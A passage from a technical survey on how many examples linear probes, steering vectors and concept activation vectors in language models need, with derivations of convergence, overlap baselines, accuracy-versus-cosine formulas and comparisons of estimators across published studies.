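The first two rows fit the formula very well. Taken at face value, they imply that about 40 to 55 stories per pole would be enough for a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, far fewer than the 273 in the running example. At 500 stories, however, the vectors agree at 0.994, above the roughly 0.98 that the formula predicts. These vectors come from disjoint halves of the full set, which covers five languages and ten genres in fixed proportions. If both halves kept those proportions, differences between languages and genres would add little to the disagreement. They would add more in draws of eight stories, which cannot cover all 50 combinations. Reused story setups could also raise the agreement at 500. In either case, the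 0.994 would measure how well the result repeats within this design, and vectors from stories with new settings might agree less.

Much of the practical advice on sample size comes from research on steering vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, measured convergence on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each pair contains the same question twice, once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the answer that does not. The activations come from the answer token at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, the thesis computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew subsets of 15 to 150 of the same pairs, 25 times at each size, and took the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at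 150, and the thesis concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for most of them.

Every subset comes from the 500 reference pairs, so part of this agreement is due to overlap. To derive the no-signal baseline, suppose the N differences g₁, …, g_N are independent noise with mean zero and average squared length T₁. The subset vector averages m of them and the reference averages all N. In the dot product of the two averages, only terms that multiply a difference by itself have a nonzero expectation. There are m of these, each with weight 1/(mN), so the expected dot product is T₁/N. The two vectors have lengths of about √(T₁/m) and √(T₁/N). Hence

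no-signal cosine ≈ (T₁/N) / √(T₁²/(mN)) = √(m/N).

For N = 500, this gives 0.17 at 15 pairs, 0.45 at 100 and 0.55 at 150. The measured values are far above these baselines, so the datasets clearly contain a signal, but 0.9 should be compared with a baseline of 0.45 rather than zero.

With a signal, the same calculation gives

cos(subset, reference) ≈ √((S + T₁/N) / (S + T₁/m)),

which one can solve for T₁/S. A dataset that reaches exactly 0.9 at 100 pairs has T₁/S of about 31. Its 100-pair vector then has a cosine of 0.87 with the truth, and two such vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs would agree at only 0.76. A dataset that reaches exactly 0.95 at 150 pairs has a cosine of 0.93 with the truth, and separate sets would agree at 0.86. The overlap flatters the vectors only slightly as estimates of the truth, and the advice to use about 150 pairs survives for researchers who would accept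 an angle of around 20 degrees. It overstates much more how well a second team with its own questions would reproduce the result.

The thesis also found that datasets on which steering works well converge faster. In these datasets the individual pair differences point in more similar directions, and the formulas show why this speeds up convergence. If two single differences have an average cosine of ρ and roughly equal lengths, the vector from m pairs has a cosine with the truth of about

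√(mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

When a typical difference has a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction, ρ is 0.25 and 15 pairs give a cosine of 0.91. When the typical cosine is 0.2, ρ is 0.04 and 15 pairs give only 0.62. A dataset's convergence curve therefore contains much the same information as the agreement among its pairs, so the link between fast convergence and successful steering is not separate evidence that agreement is linked to successful steering.

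Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, make a stronger claim about the same 36 datasets. They write that vectors from 5 to 30 samples vary so widely that the variation hides differences between prompt types, whereas vectors from 200 to 500 samples have cosines above 0.99. If those larger samples were independent, a cosine of 0.99 at 200 pairs would imply that T₁/S is about 2. A vector from 15 pairs would then already have a cosine of 0.94 with the true direction, which is hard to reconcile with the datasets in the thesis whose directions settle more slowly. Overlap between samples probably explains part of the discrepancy. Each dataset has 1,000 samples, so two random draws of 500 from the full set share about 250, and pure noise would give a cosine of 0.5. Draws from a smaller training pool would share more.

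### The 1/N theorem and the examples it holds fixed

Scherbakov and colleagues and the thesis both draw positive and negative examples together. Researchers sample the two classes differently for concept activation vectors, which they mainly use to explain image classifiers. They collect a few dozen examples of a concept, such as images of stripes, and train a linear classifier to separate them from random images. The classifier's weight vector is the concept activation vector. Random images are plentiful, so software usually draws a new set for every run, and the vector changes each time.

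Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove how fast this variation shrinks for logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. Hold the n concept examples fixed, draw N random examples from a distribution F₀, and let β_N be the fitted weight vector. As N grows,

√N (β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, V),

for a limiting vector β_∞ and a fixed covariance matrix V. With a further technical condition that keeps rare extreme fits from dominating the average, the total variance of β_N is tr(V)/N to leading order. Ten times as many random examples cut it to a tenth.

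The proof makes four assumptions:

- Random activations surround the mean of the concept activations, so that in every direction some fixed share of them lies beyond it.
- The intercept α_N falls towards minus infinity at the rate that the growing imbalance between the classes requires, which means that N exp(α_N) approaches a finite constant.
- The weight vector β_N converges to a limit β_∞.
- The random activations have light tails. Bounded and normal distributions both qualify.

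The third assumption already assumes that the direction settles, so the theorem adds only the rate and the shape of the remaining error. The mean difference doesn't need this assumption. With the concept examples fixed, its total variance is exactly tr(Σ_z)/N, where Σ_z is the covariance of the random activations.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the rate on four types of data. For images, they used several networks trained on ImageNet, with visual concepts such as "striped" and "dotted". For tabular data, they used a small network that predicts income from census records, with sex as the concept. For text, they used a BERT sentiment classifier and SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For combined images and text, they used CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. At each N from 10 to 300, they trained 50 vectors on separate random draws, and they repeated the experiment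 ten times.

They conclude that variance falls roughly as 1/N in all four settings, but their fitted curves follow that law more closely for some classifiers than for others. Each curve has the form a/N + b, and a pure 1/N law would cut the variance by a factor of 30 between N = 10 and N = 300. At an intermediate layer of ResNet-50, the fitted curve for the mean difference, 7.24/N + 0.011, falls by a factor of 21. The curve for logistic regression, 7.71/N + 0.100, falls by a factor of 7. The curve for hinge loss, which linear support vector machines use, is 3.01/N + 0.488 and falls by a factor of only 1.6. The theorem describes large N, and within the tested range the constant b can be larger than a/N.

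A low variance in this theorem also leaves out half of the sampling error. For the mean difference,

T = tr(Σ_x)/n + tr(Σ_z)/N,

where Σ_x is the covariance of the concept activations, and only the second term falls as N grows. Put the running example into this setting, with 32 concept examples as the positive class and N random examples as the negative class. The concept examples contribute 2,048/32 = 64 to T however many random examples one adds. At N = 320, two runs with the same concept examples agree at 0.95, but each has a cosine of only 0.69 with the true direction. With unlimited random examples the runs would agree perfectly, and the cosine with the truth would stop at 0.71.

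In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and kept the procedure for random examples the same. They found that larger concept sets generally gave less variable vectors in all four settings, but they add that a larger set can still represent the concept badly. In a theoretical treatment, *Concept activation vectors* (2025) draws both classes from distributions with their own means and covariances, so the fitted vector's covariance accounts for randomness in the concept examples. This model is appropriate for asking whether another person's stripe images would give the same direction.

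Researchers often want a summary score rather than the vector itself. In TCAV, the method for which concept activation vectors were designed, the score is the share of zebra images for which moving the image's activation a small step along the vector would raise the network's "zebra" output. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most settings, as training examples were added, the variance of this score levelled off while the variance of the vector kept falling.

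Their explanation is that the score counts only signs. The sensitivity of one image is the dot product of the vector with the gradient of the output, so its variance also falls as 1/N. But if β_∞ is perpendicular to the gradient, the true sensitivity is zero, and the sign of the estimate depends on the remaining error, however small. Suppose this is true of a fifth of the zebra images, and their gradients are similar. Each new vector then gives them all the same sign, positive or negative, and the score jumps between, say, 0.6 and 0.8 at any N. Exact perpendicularity should be rare. If an image's true sensitivity is only close to zero, its sign will settle once N is large enough, so some of the observed plateaus may be slow declines.

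The variance of a score averaged over s independent runs falls as 1/s, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs of moderate size for a stable score and one run with as many random examples as possible for a stable vector. Neither choice reduces the error from the concept examples, which all the runs share.

### Drawing a learning curve for a direction

Held-out accuracy usually levels off well before the direction stops changing, so a researcher who needs the direction has to plot its convergence separately. The following procedure avoids the overlap baseline and works for any estimator.

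1. Divide the data into a training pool and a reference set that share no pairs, topics, speakers or other common sources. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows why separate examples are not enough. It extracted emotion directions from a speech model using recordings of ten speakers, and attributes about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions to the shared speakers. With directions from separate halves of the speakers, anger agreed with itself at 0.65 and with surprise at 0.60.

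2. Choose training sizes that grow by a constant factor, such as 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 per class, because each doubling shrinks the tangent of the angle by the same proportion.

3. At each size, draw 25 or more subsets from the pool without replacement, keep twins together, refit the direction, and record its cosine with the reference direction. Plot the average and the spread. As the subsets approach the size of the pool they become nearly identical and the spread shrinks towards zero, which says nothing about stability.

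4. Correct for error in the reference. Estimate the reference's own cosine with the truth from its split-half cosines ρ, using the formula √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)). With many splits, follow *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*: average 2ρ/(1 + ρ) over them, replace a negative average with zero, and take the square root last. Dividing the learning curve by the result gives the curve one would have obtained with a perfect reference.

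5. Repeat the third step with shuffled labels. For matched pairs, swap the labels within a randomly chosen half of the pairs. For unpaired examples, permute the labels across the whole training subset.

In the running example, suppose a researcher has 500 examples per class and reserves 250 of them to compute a reference direction, which has a cosine of 0.89 with the true direction. At 32 training examples per class, the measured cosine with the reference would average 0.52, and dividing by 0.89 gives the correct value of 0.58. Without this correction, even a perfect estimate would score only 0.89, and the researcher might conclude that more data had stopped helping.

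The shuffled curve should average zero because the reference is separate, but its values spread more widely than the random baseline of 1/√d predicts. Shuffling mixes the two classes, so the errors follow the total covariance. In the running example, the total variance is 17 along the true direction and 1 along every other axis, so the cosines between shuffled directions and the true one have a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with 0.022 under the random baseline. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore ordinary for shuffled labels, even though it would look highly significant against that baseline.

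When data are too scarce for a separate reference, the direction trained on all N examples can serve as the reference, provided that the shuffled-label curve is computed the same way. The researcher shuffles the labels of all N examples, computes both the reference direction and the directions for subsets of m examples from those same shuffled labels, and repeats this for many shuffles. The shuffled-label curve should lie close to √(m/N), and only the part of the real curve above it is evidence of a signal. Both curves equal 1 at m = N by construction, so the comparison is most informative at small m.

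## Why accuracy levels off before the direction does

In the running example, a mean-difference direction computed from 8 examples per class is about 70 degrees from the true direction, yet it classifies 91 per cent of new activations correctly. With 32 examples per class, accuracy rises to 99 per cent, but the angle only falls to 55 degrees. More data can then add at most one percentage point of accuracy, although the angle is still more than half of its original 90 degrees.

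### Accuracy as a function of the cosine

Let w be a probe direction of length one whose cosine with the true direction is c, and set the threshold midway between the true class means. The means are √S apart, so their projections onto w are c√S apart, and each is c√S/2 from the threshold. In the running example the noise has variance one along every direction. A positive example therefore falls on the correct side with probability

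accuracy = Φ(c√S/2),

and by symmetry so does a negative one. For S = 64 this is Φ(4c). AUROC, by the formula from Ying and colleagues, is Φ(c√S/√2), which levels off even sooner.

| Examples per class | Cosine with the truth | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.9995 |
| 128 | 0.82 | 0.9995 | above 0.9999 |
| 320 | 0.91 | 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

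With one example per class, AUROC gets at least halfway from chance to a perfect score, while the cosine needs 21 examples per class to reach 0.5. A real probe must also estimate its threshold, but this reduces accuracy only slightly. With 8 examples per class, setting the threshold at the midpoint of the estimated means lowers average accuracy from 0.909 to 0.902.

Solving the formula for the cosine at accuracy a gives c = 2Φ⁻¹(a)/√S. In the running example, an accuracy of 0.99 implies a cosine of 0.58. Varshney found that the class means of harmful and harmless prompts were at least 33 standard deviations apart. With that gap and equally strong noise in every direction, the same accuracy would imply a cosine of only 0.14, so a probe could be 82 degrees off and still classify 99 per cent of examples correctly. Accuracy is a better measure of the direction when the classes overlap heavily.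 With S = 4, accuracy rises from 0.63 to 0.72 to 0.82 as the cosine rises from 0.33 to 0.58 to 0.91.

Probes on trained language models often reach nearly perfect accuracy. *Calibrated concept profiles* found accuracies of at least 0.99 for 145 to 148 of 164 concepts at every trained checkpoint it examined, so accuracy barely distinguished one concept, layer or checkpoint from another. The median margin still changed, rising from 13.8 early in training to 16.5 later, then falling to 14.8 at the end.

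A direction can remain poorly determined even with far more than 32 examples. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on different 500-example subsets of one dataset had an average pairwise cosine of 0.25. In the running example, two independent mean-difference directions with a cosine of 0.25 between them each have a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction and an accuracy of 0.98. The paper attributes the disagreement between its probes partly to different local minima. If the probes are logistic regressions, that cannot be the reason, because the loss is convex and has no separate local minima. More likely causes are sampling error and the fact that many different vectors can separate the same training examples.

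### Why high-dimensional noise does little harm to accuracy

A direction with a large error can classify well because the error rarely lines up with the noise in a new activation. To see how this depends on dimension, let both classes have covariance Σ, and recall that θ = δ + e, the true difference plus the sampling error. The projected class means are about S apart before one rescales θ to length one. The variance of the projected noise is θᵀΣθ, which averages

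δᵀΣδ + 2 tr(Σ²)/n.

The second term equals T tr(Σ)/D, where D = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²) is the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the noise occupies. Hence

accuracy ≈ Φ(S / (2√(δᵀΣδ + T tr(Σ)/D))).

D appears here but not in the formula for the cosine, √(S/(S + T)). Suppose we keep the total noise in the running example the same but concentrate nearly all of it in 100 dimensions perpendicular to the true direction. At 32 examples per class, the cosine is still 0.58, but accuracy drops from 0.99 to 0.73.

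Neuroscientists developed this kind of analysis to explain how animals and artificial networks learn new categories from very few examples. *When predict can also explain* (2024) applies it to a classifier built from k examples per class with a midpoint threshold, and also derives the error rate as the tail of a normal distribution. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) identifies three ways to reduce few-shot error: moving the class centres farther apart, spreading the noise over more dimensions, and reducing the noise along the line between the centres (the term δᵀΣδ above).

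Training the network makes these conditions more favourable. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes linear classifiers that learn to separate unfamiliar animals, such as coatis and numbats, from one or a few pictures of each. The classifiers generalise very well on a trained network's features but poorly on a randomly initialised network's. High few-shot accuracy is therefore evidence about the network's features, but the classifier's direction may still be mostly error.

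### How much data a monitoring probe needs

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measures learning curves for probes that monitor chatbot conversations. One probe detects high-stakes situations, another detects replies that could harm a person, and a third checks whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The paper uses fourteen test distributions, four for each of the first two concepts and six for the third. The high-stakes tests include medical transcriptions and doctor–patient dialogues. Each instruction test covers one way of failing, such as refusing a harmless question or contradicting a supplied document.

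Four language models wrote the training conversations from either a general prompt, which defined the concept and gave an example, or a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. For most points on the curves, Checkervarty drew eight class-balanced training sets of the given size, between 10 and 590 conversations, and trained a linear probe on each using activations from layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT. The probe scores every token and takes a weighted average of the scores. Probes of this kind reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts when trained by cross-validation on the test distributions, so the activations contain enough information to detect each one.

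The following averages are for conversations that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote from the detailed prompt.

| Training conversations | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.651 | 0.585 |
| 30 | 0.882 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| 80 | 0.913 | 0.888 | 0.724 |
| 170 | 0.934 | 0.908 | 0.801 |
| 590 | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.932 |

At 590 conversations the three probes look about equally good, and only the earlier points show how differently they got there. To compare such curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with a log-logistic function,

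A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ),

where n is now the total number of training conversations, L the starting level, U the final level and k the steepness. At n = m the curve has made half of its gain, so m is called the half-gain size. Its median was 22 for high-stakes, 22 for harmful and 164 for instruction.

The ordering of the concepts hardly depended on how the data were made. Across 383 curves from four probed models, the test distribution explained 42 to 45 per cent of the variance in log m, mostly through differences between concepts. The generator, the probed model and the prompt together explained less than 10 per cent. Individual fits are imprecise because each estimates four parameters from six or seven sizes. For a third of the curves that rose, the 95 per cent interval for m spanned more than a factor of ten.

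These half-gain sizes are for AUROC, and the direction may need many more examples. In the running example, the cosine needed about 20 times as many examples as AUROC to reach half of its gain. That ratio may not hold for Gemma, but an AUROC plateau at 110 conversations isn't evidence that the weight vector has settled.

### Coverage

The instruction tests cover six kinds of conversation, while the tests for each of the other concepts cover four, so the instruction probe might need somewhat more data. To test this, Checkervarty trained probes on three versions of each dataset: only conversations of the same kind as the test, the whole mixture, and the mixture without that kind. He then repeated the comparison with real conversations instead of generated ones. The table gives the median for generated data first, then for real data.

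| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, same kind only | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, whole mixture | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| Share of the gain left without the test's own kind | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.51 |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

When the examples are all of one kind, the instruction probe learns nearly as fast as the others. It needs more data overall because training on one kind of failure helps it little in detecting another. Refusing a harmless question and answering from an outdated document are both failures to follow an instruction, but a probe that detects the first may miss the second. High-stakes conversations of one kind, by contrast, can replace those of another almost completely. Checkervarty calculates that this difference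 in coverage accounts for 79 per cent of the gap in log half-gain size between instruction and the other two concepts on generated data, and 66 per cent on real data.

In the same study, the mean-difference directions for different kinds of conversation were close to perpendicular for all three concepts. Yet a direction from one kind classified the others with an AUROC of 0.82 for instruction, 0.85 for harmful and 0.95 for high-stakes. This is less surprising given the accuracy formula, since a cosine of 0.3 is enough for an AUROC of 0.95 in the running example. Sampling error may also have made the directions look more perpendicular than they are. If each direction came from a single generated set of 600 conversations, it used only about 50 to 75 examples per class.

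The evidence for a general rule is thin because it covers only three concepts, and there are exceptions. For one of the harmful tests, generated conversations of the same kind as the test were worse training data than the rest of the mixture. But the ordering of the concepts also held on three smaller models and on the real conversations.

Coverage may also explain an older result that led Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) to suggest that linear probes need little data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, they trained probes on up to 41 datasets of correct and incorrect answers and tested them on eight datasets from other tasks. With LLaMA2-7b-chat, 10 examples per dataset did about as well as 800, but adding more training tasks generally raised accuracy.

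But 41 datasets with 10 examples each make 410 examples, spread over many kinds of question. If truthfulness probes resemble Checkervarty's, 10 examples of one kind already provide about half of what a probe can learn from that kind, and another 790 of the same kind cannot make up for kinds that are missing. Missing kinds did limit accuracy, since the logistic regression probe's average rose from 69 to 79 per cent when the training data also included the test dataset. The figure of 10 may also understate the amount of labelled data, because the method used a further 100 validation examples per dataset to select which attention heads to read.

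### Measuring the whole learning curve

A single accuracy figure records where a learning curve ends but not how quickly it rises. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes both. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels at log₂K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total length of the message is

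t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where the sum covers every label after the first block, and pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label. A label with probability 0.5 costs one bit, and one with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. A probe that learns early therefore produces a shorter message than one that reaches the same accuracy late.

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that had two hidden layers. One task was to predict each word's part of speech. In a control task, every distinct word had a randomly chosen tag, which a probe can only memorise. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3 per cent) than on parts of speech (93.7 per cent), but the message for the control task was much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Message length was also less sensitive to the random seed,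 and ranked the layers the same way for all five seeds. Accuracy was slightly higher at the first layer above the lowest than at the second with one seed, but the order was reversed with another.

The message length depends on the probe's confidence as well as its decisions, and on small, separable datasets an unpenalised logistic regression probe can become as confident as its training time allows. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.001, that one label adds about 10 bits to the message. Two researchers with the same data but different stopping rules could therefore get different lengths. The message will also be short if the probe predicts well early on, and in the running example the probe predicts well while its direction is still far from the true one.

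### What the error bars on accuracy cover

Section after section of a results table may show perfect accuracy on test sets that are too small to justify much confidence. If a probe's true accuracy is a, it classifies k independent test examples without a mistake with probability aᵏ. The exact 95 per cent binomial interval after a perfect score starts at the value of a for which this probability is 2.5 per cent:

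a = 0.025^(1/k).

If a probe classifies all 16 test examples correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy has a lower end of 0.79, the figure that Reblitz-Richardson reports for the moral probes. In the running example, a probe with an accuracy of 0.79 could have a cosine of only 0.2 with the true direction, which about three training examples per class are enough to reach. The lower end rises to 0.96 with 100 correct answers out of 100, and to 0.99 with 367 out of 367.

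The lower bound of 0.79 may be too high, because the calculation treats the 16 test examples as independent when they form eight matched pairs. If the probe always classified both examples in a pair correctly or both incorrectly, there would be only eight independent results, and the lower bound would be 0.63. Reblitz-Richardson also reports the best accuracy over 16 layers. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.9 has a 19 per cent chance of a perfect score at any one layer. If the layers' errors were independent, the chance of at least one perfect score among the 16 would be 96 per cent. The layers share their test texts, so the real chance is probably lower, but the maximum is still biased upwards.

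The binomial interval describes one trained probe. Another training set or another random seed would give a probe with a different true accuracy. If a researcher trains B probes, each on an independent training set with a new seed, and scores them all on the same M test examples, the variance of their average accuracy is roughly

a(1 − a)/M + (V_draw + V_seed)/B,

where V_draw is the variance due to the training examples and V_seed the variance due to the seed. The first term is an upper limit, which applies when all the probes make the same mistakes. More training runs reduce the second term, but they cannot remove the part of the test-set error that all the probes share.

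In the running example, with 8 training examples per class, a probe's true accuracy varies between training sets with a standard deviation of about 0.015. Scoring one probe on 16 test examples adds a standard error of 0.07. A larger test set would therefore improve the accuracy estimate much more than further training runs would.

Published error bars often include only some of these sources. *No Answer Needed* (2025), which trains probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, averages ten runs at each training size. This smooths the learning curve, but a researcher who can train only once also needs to know the spread between runs. Checkervarty's error bars show the spread over training draws, and he puts the standard error of the gain between neighbouring training sizes at 0.005 to 0.01. Every draw uses the same test conversations, and the smallest distribution has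 86 of them. With 86 conversations, a measured accuracy of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.03. Much of this error cancels when comparing two training sizes on the same conversations, but it remains when comparing different concepts.

To separate the sources, one can train with several seeds on each of several training sets. The spread between seeds on the same training set estimates V_seed, and the additional spread between training sets estimates V_draw. Resampling the test examples, with twins kept together, gives the test-set error. Ordinary cross-validation mixes all three sources, because each fold changes both the training and test examples and may also change the seed.

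### Planning the number of examples

Checkervarty's results suggest a way to estimate how much training data a new concept needs. List the K kinds of conversation it covers, generate some examples of each, train a probe on one kind at a time and measure its average AUROC τ on the others. The half-gain size for the whole mixture is then about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − τ)

times the size for a single kind, which was 7 to 17 conversations in his data. The multiplier is 1 if the kinds are interchangeable and K if a probe trained on one is at chance on the others. For real instruction data, with K = 6 and τ = 0.59, it is 5.1, compared with a measured ratio of 4.7. It was within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of 14 test distributions with real data, but for only 8 of 13 with generated data.

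An earlier method addresses a different problem, which is how many examples one needs to tell two probes apart. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, start with a pilot study and measure the difference Δ between the two accuracies. They then use a bound from learning theory to find a training size at which neither accuracy should be more than Δ/2 from its best possible value:

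n = 8 ln(2|F|/δ₀)/Δ²,

where |F| is the number of possible probes and δ₀ = 10⁻⁸ is the permitted chance of failure. For logistic regression on 768-dimensional activations, they obtain roughly 384/Δ². A difference of 0.13 thus calls for about 22,000 training examples, and one of 0.03 for over 400,000.

These numbers are best treated as a rule of thumb because Zhu and colleagues miscount the possible probes. They multiply 2³², the number of values a 32-bit weight can take, by the number of weights. Each weight can take any of its values independently, so they should instead raise 2³² to the power of the number of weights. The correct count would increase the recommended sizes by a factor of about 350. Zhu and colleagues also extend the bound to Voita and Titov's message length, where it becomes looser in proportion to n/t₁, which is 1,000 if the first block contains 0.1 per cent of the data.

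Their simulations are more useful than the bound. They repeatedly draw test sets of a given size and apply McNemar's test, which compares how often only the first probe is correct with how often only the second is. The share of significant results estimates the test's power, and they aim for at least 0.8. When they compared the language model BERT with a version damaged by training on scrambled text, 256 test examples were enough. Comparing BERT with GloVe, a simpler method that gives each word a fixed vector, required 4,096 on a task about verb tense, and 1,024 were too few.

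By the same reasoning, an improving direction is hard to detect through accuracy. In the running example, going from 32 to 320 training examples per class brings the direction 30 degrees closer to the true direction and raises accuracy from 0.990 to 0.9999. The second probe makes almost no mistakes, so McNemar's test becomes significant once the first probe has made about six mistakes that the second avoids. An 80 per cent chance of seeing that many requires about 760 test examples.

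## How the choice of estimator changes stability

In the running example, the mean difference and the logistic weight vector converge on the same direction because the noise is equally strong along every axis. With correlated noise, they converge on different directions no matter how much data there is. One may also converge much faster than the other, so a claim that a concept's direction is stable refers to a particular estimator.

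### Weight vector and activation pattern

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates,

x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e,

where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and e is normal noise with mean zero and variance one. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves exactly y, so the weight vector (1, −1) classifies every example correctly. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference lies along (1, 0), 45 degrees away. A classifier that projects onto the mean difference uses only x₁, and its accuracy is Φ(1) = 0.84.

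The second coordinate is independent of the label and gets its weight only because it cancels the noise in the first. If it contained the noise at half strength, the best weights would be (1, −2), and the second coordinate would have the larger weight in absolute value.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) analysed this problem for classifiers trained on brain recordings. They convert the weight vector w into the activation pattern a = Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix. In the example, Σ has variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, so a = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* computes patterns from brain scans using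 these covariances, which avoids forming the full matrix Σ.

Which vector to interpret depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who needs to know where in the brain a function originates, with someone communicating with a paralysed patient through a brain–computer interface, who needs an accurate readout. In a language model, a detector should use the weight vector. The pattern describes how activations differ between the classes and is usually the better candidate for steering. For example, steering along the weight vector (1, −1) would lower x₂, which a change of label never does.

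For two-class probes, the pattern is often just the mean difference at another scale. Least-squares regression of the labels on the activations satisfies

Σw = Cov(x, y),

with both covariances computed on the training data. If half the labels are +1 and half −1, the right-hand side is θ/2, so the pattern is proportional to the mean difference however accurate the probe is. The same holds for any probe that gives every training example a score of exactly +1 or −1. Logistic regression satisfies the identity only approximately.

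### Agreement between training folds

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared the stability of all three vectors. They let LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step, then copied single activations from the reasoning into a second run whose prompt asked only for the answer. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the second run then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. They trained 150 penalised logistic probes to separate recovering from failed activations, one for each combination of 25 tasks, two models and three layers per model. At the middle layer, the average AUROC on unseen questions was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

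They divided each task's questions into five folds and trained every probe five times, leaving out a different fold each time. For each probe, they recorded the lowest cosine similarity between any two of its five versions. The table gives the medians.

| Vector | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vector | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Activation pattern | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |

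The last two rows are nearly the same measurement because the median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99, as expected from the least-squares identity. The weight vector's median cosine with the pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen.

All the values in the table are inflated because any two of the five training sets share three of their four folds. If the labels carried no information, two mean-difference directions would still have an expected cosine of 0.75. With a signal, the expected cosine is

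1 − ¼ T/(S + T),

which one can solve for S/(S + T), the agreement to expect between training sets with no questions in common. For the mean difference, 0.99 becomes 0.96. If the formula also held for weight vectors, 0.82 and 0.84 would become 0.28 and 0.36. These are rough figures, since a logistic weight vector is not an average and the least similar pair is a pessimistic choice. But the gap between the estimators is probably much wider than 0.82 against 0.99 suggests.

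Other studies also find a wide angle between the two kinds of direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studies language models' failures on medical questions, reports cosines of 0.23 to 0.54 between weight vectors and contrastive vectors. The two methods were almost equally accurate, at 51.2 and 51.5 per cent. For the moral probes, Reblitz-Richardson reports cosines of 0.67 to 0.72 between weight vector and mean difference. The choice of estimator also affected the geometry that study set out to measure. At the first layer, the six mean-difference directions had an average cosine of 0.41 with one another, compared with 0.22 for the weight vectors.

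### What a ridge penalty does to the direction

A weight vector is less stable than a mean difference largely because it depends on the inverse of the covariance. For example, Fisher's discriminant is Σ_w⁻¹θ, where Σ_w is the within-class covariance and θ is the mean difference. With n examples per class, the sampling error in θ along an axis with variance v has variance 2v/n. Multiplying by Σ_w⁻¹ divides the error by v, so its variance becomes 2/(nv), which is largest where the activations vary least. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, these low-variance dimensions can hide real agreement between probes.

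A ridge penalty limits this effect by adding λ‖w‖² to the loss. For least squares, the fitted direction becomes

w ∝ (Σ_w + λI)⁻¹θ,

so the component of θ along an axis with variance v is divided by v + λ instead of v. With λ = 0 this is the discriminant. When λ is much larger than every variance, all components are divided by nearly the same number and the direction approaches the mean difference.

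Penalised logistic regression has the same limit. A strong penalty keeps all scores near zero, so every training example contributes about equally to the gradient, and with balanced classes these contributions add up to a multiple of θ. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect if the weights start at zero, because the first step also lies along θ. Adding noise to the training activations is another way to regularise.

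To see how much a penalty can help, change the running example so that half of the coordinates off the true axis have variance 1.9 and the other half 0.1. The total variance stays the same, and so does the true direction for both estimators. With 32 examples per class and a known covariance matrix, the formulas give:

| Estimator | Cosine with the truth | Cosine between two independent fits | Mahalanobis cosine between them | Accuracy |
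|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.969 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.992 |
| Discriminant, λ = 0 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.990 |

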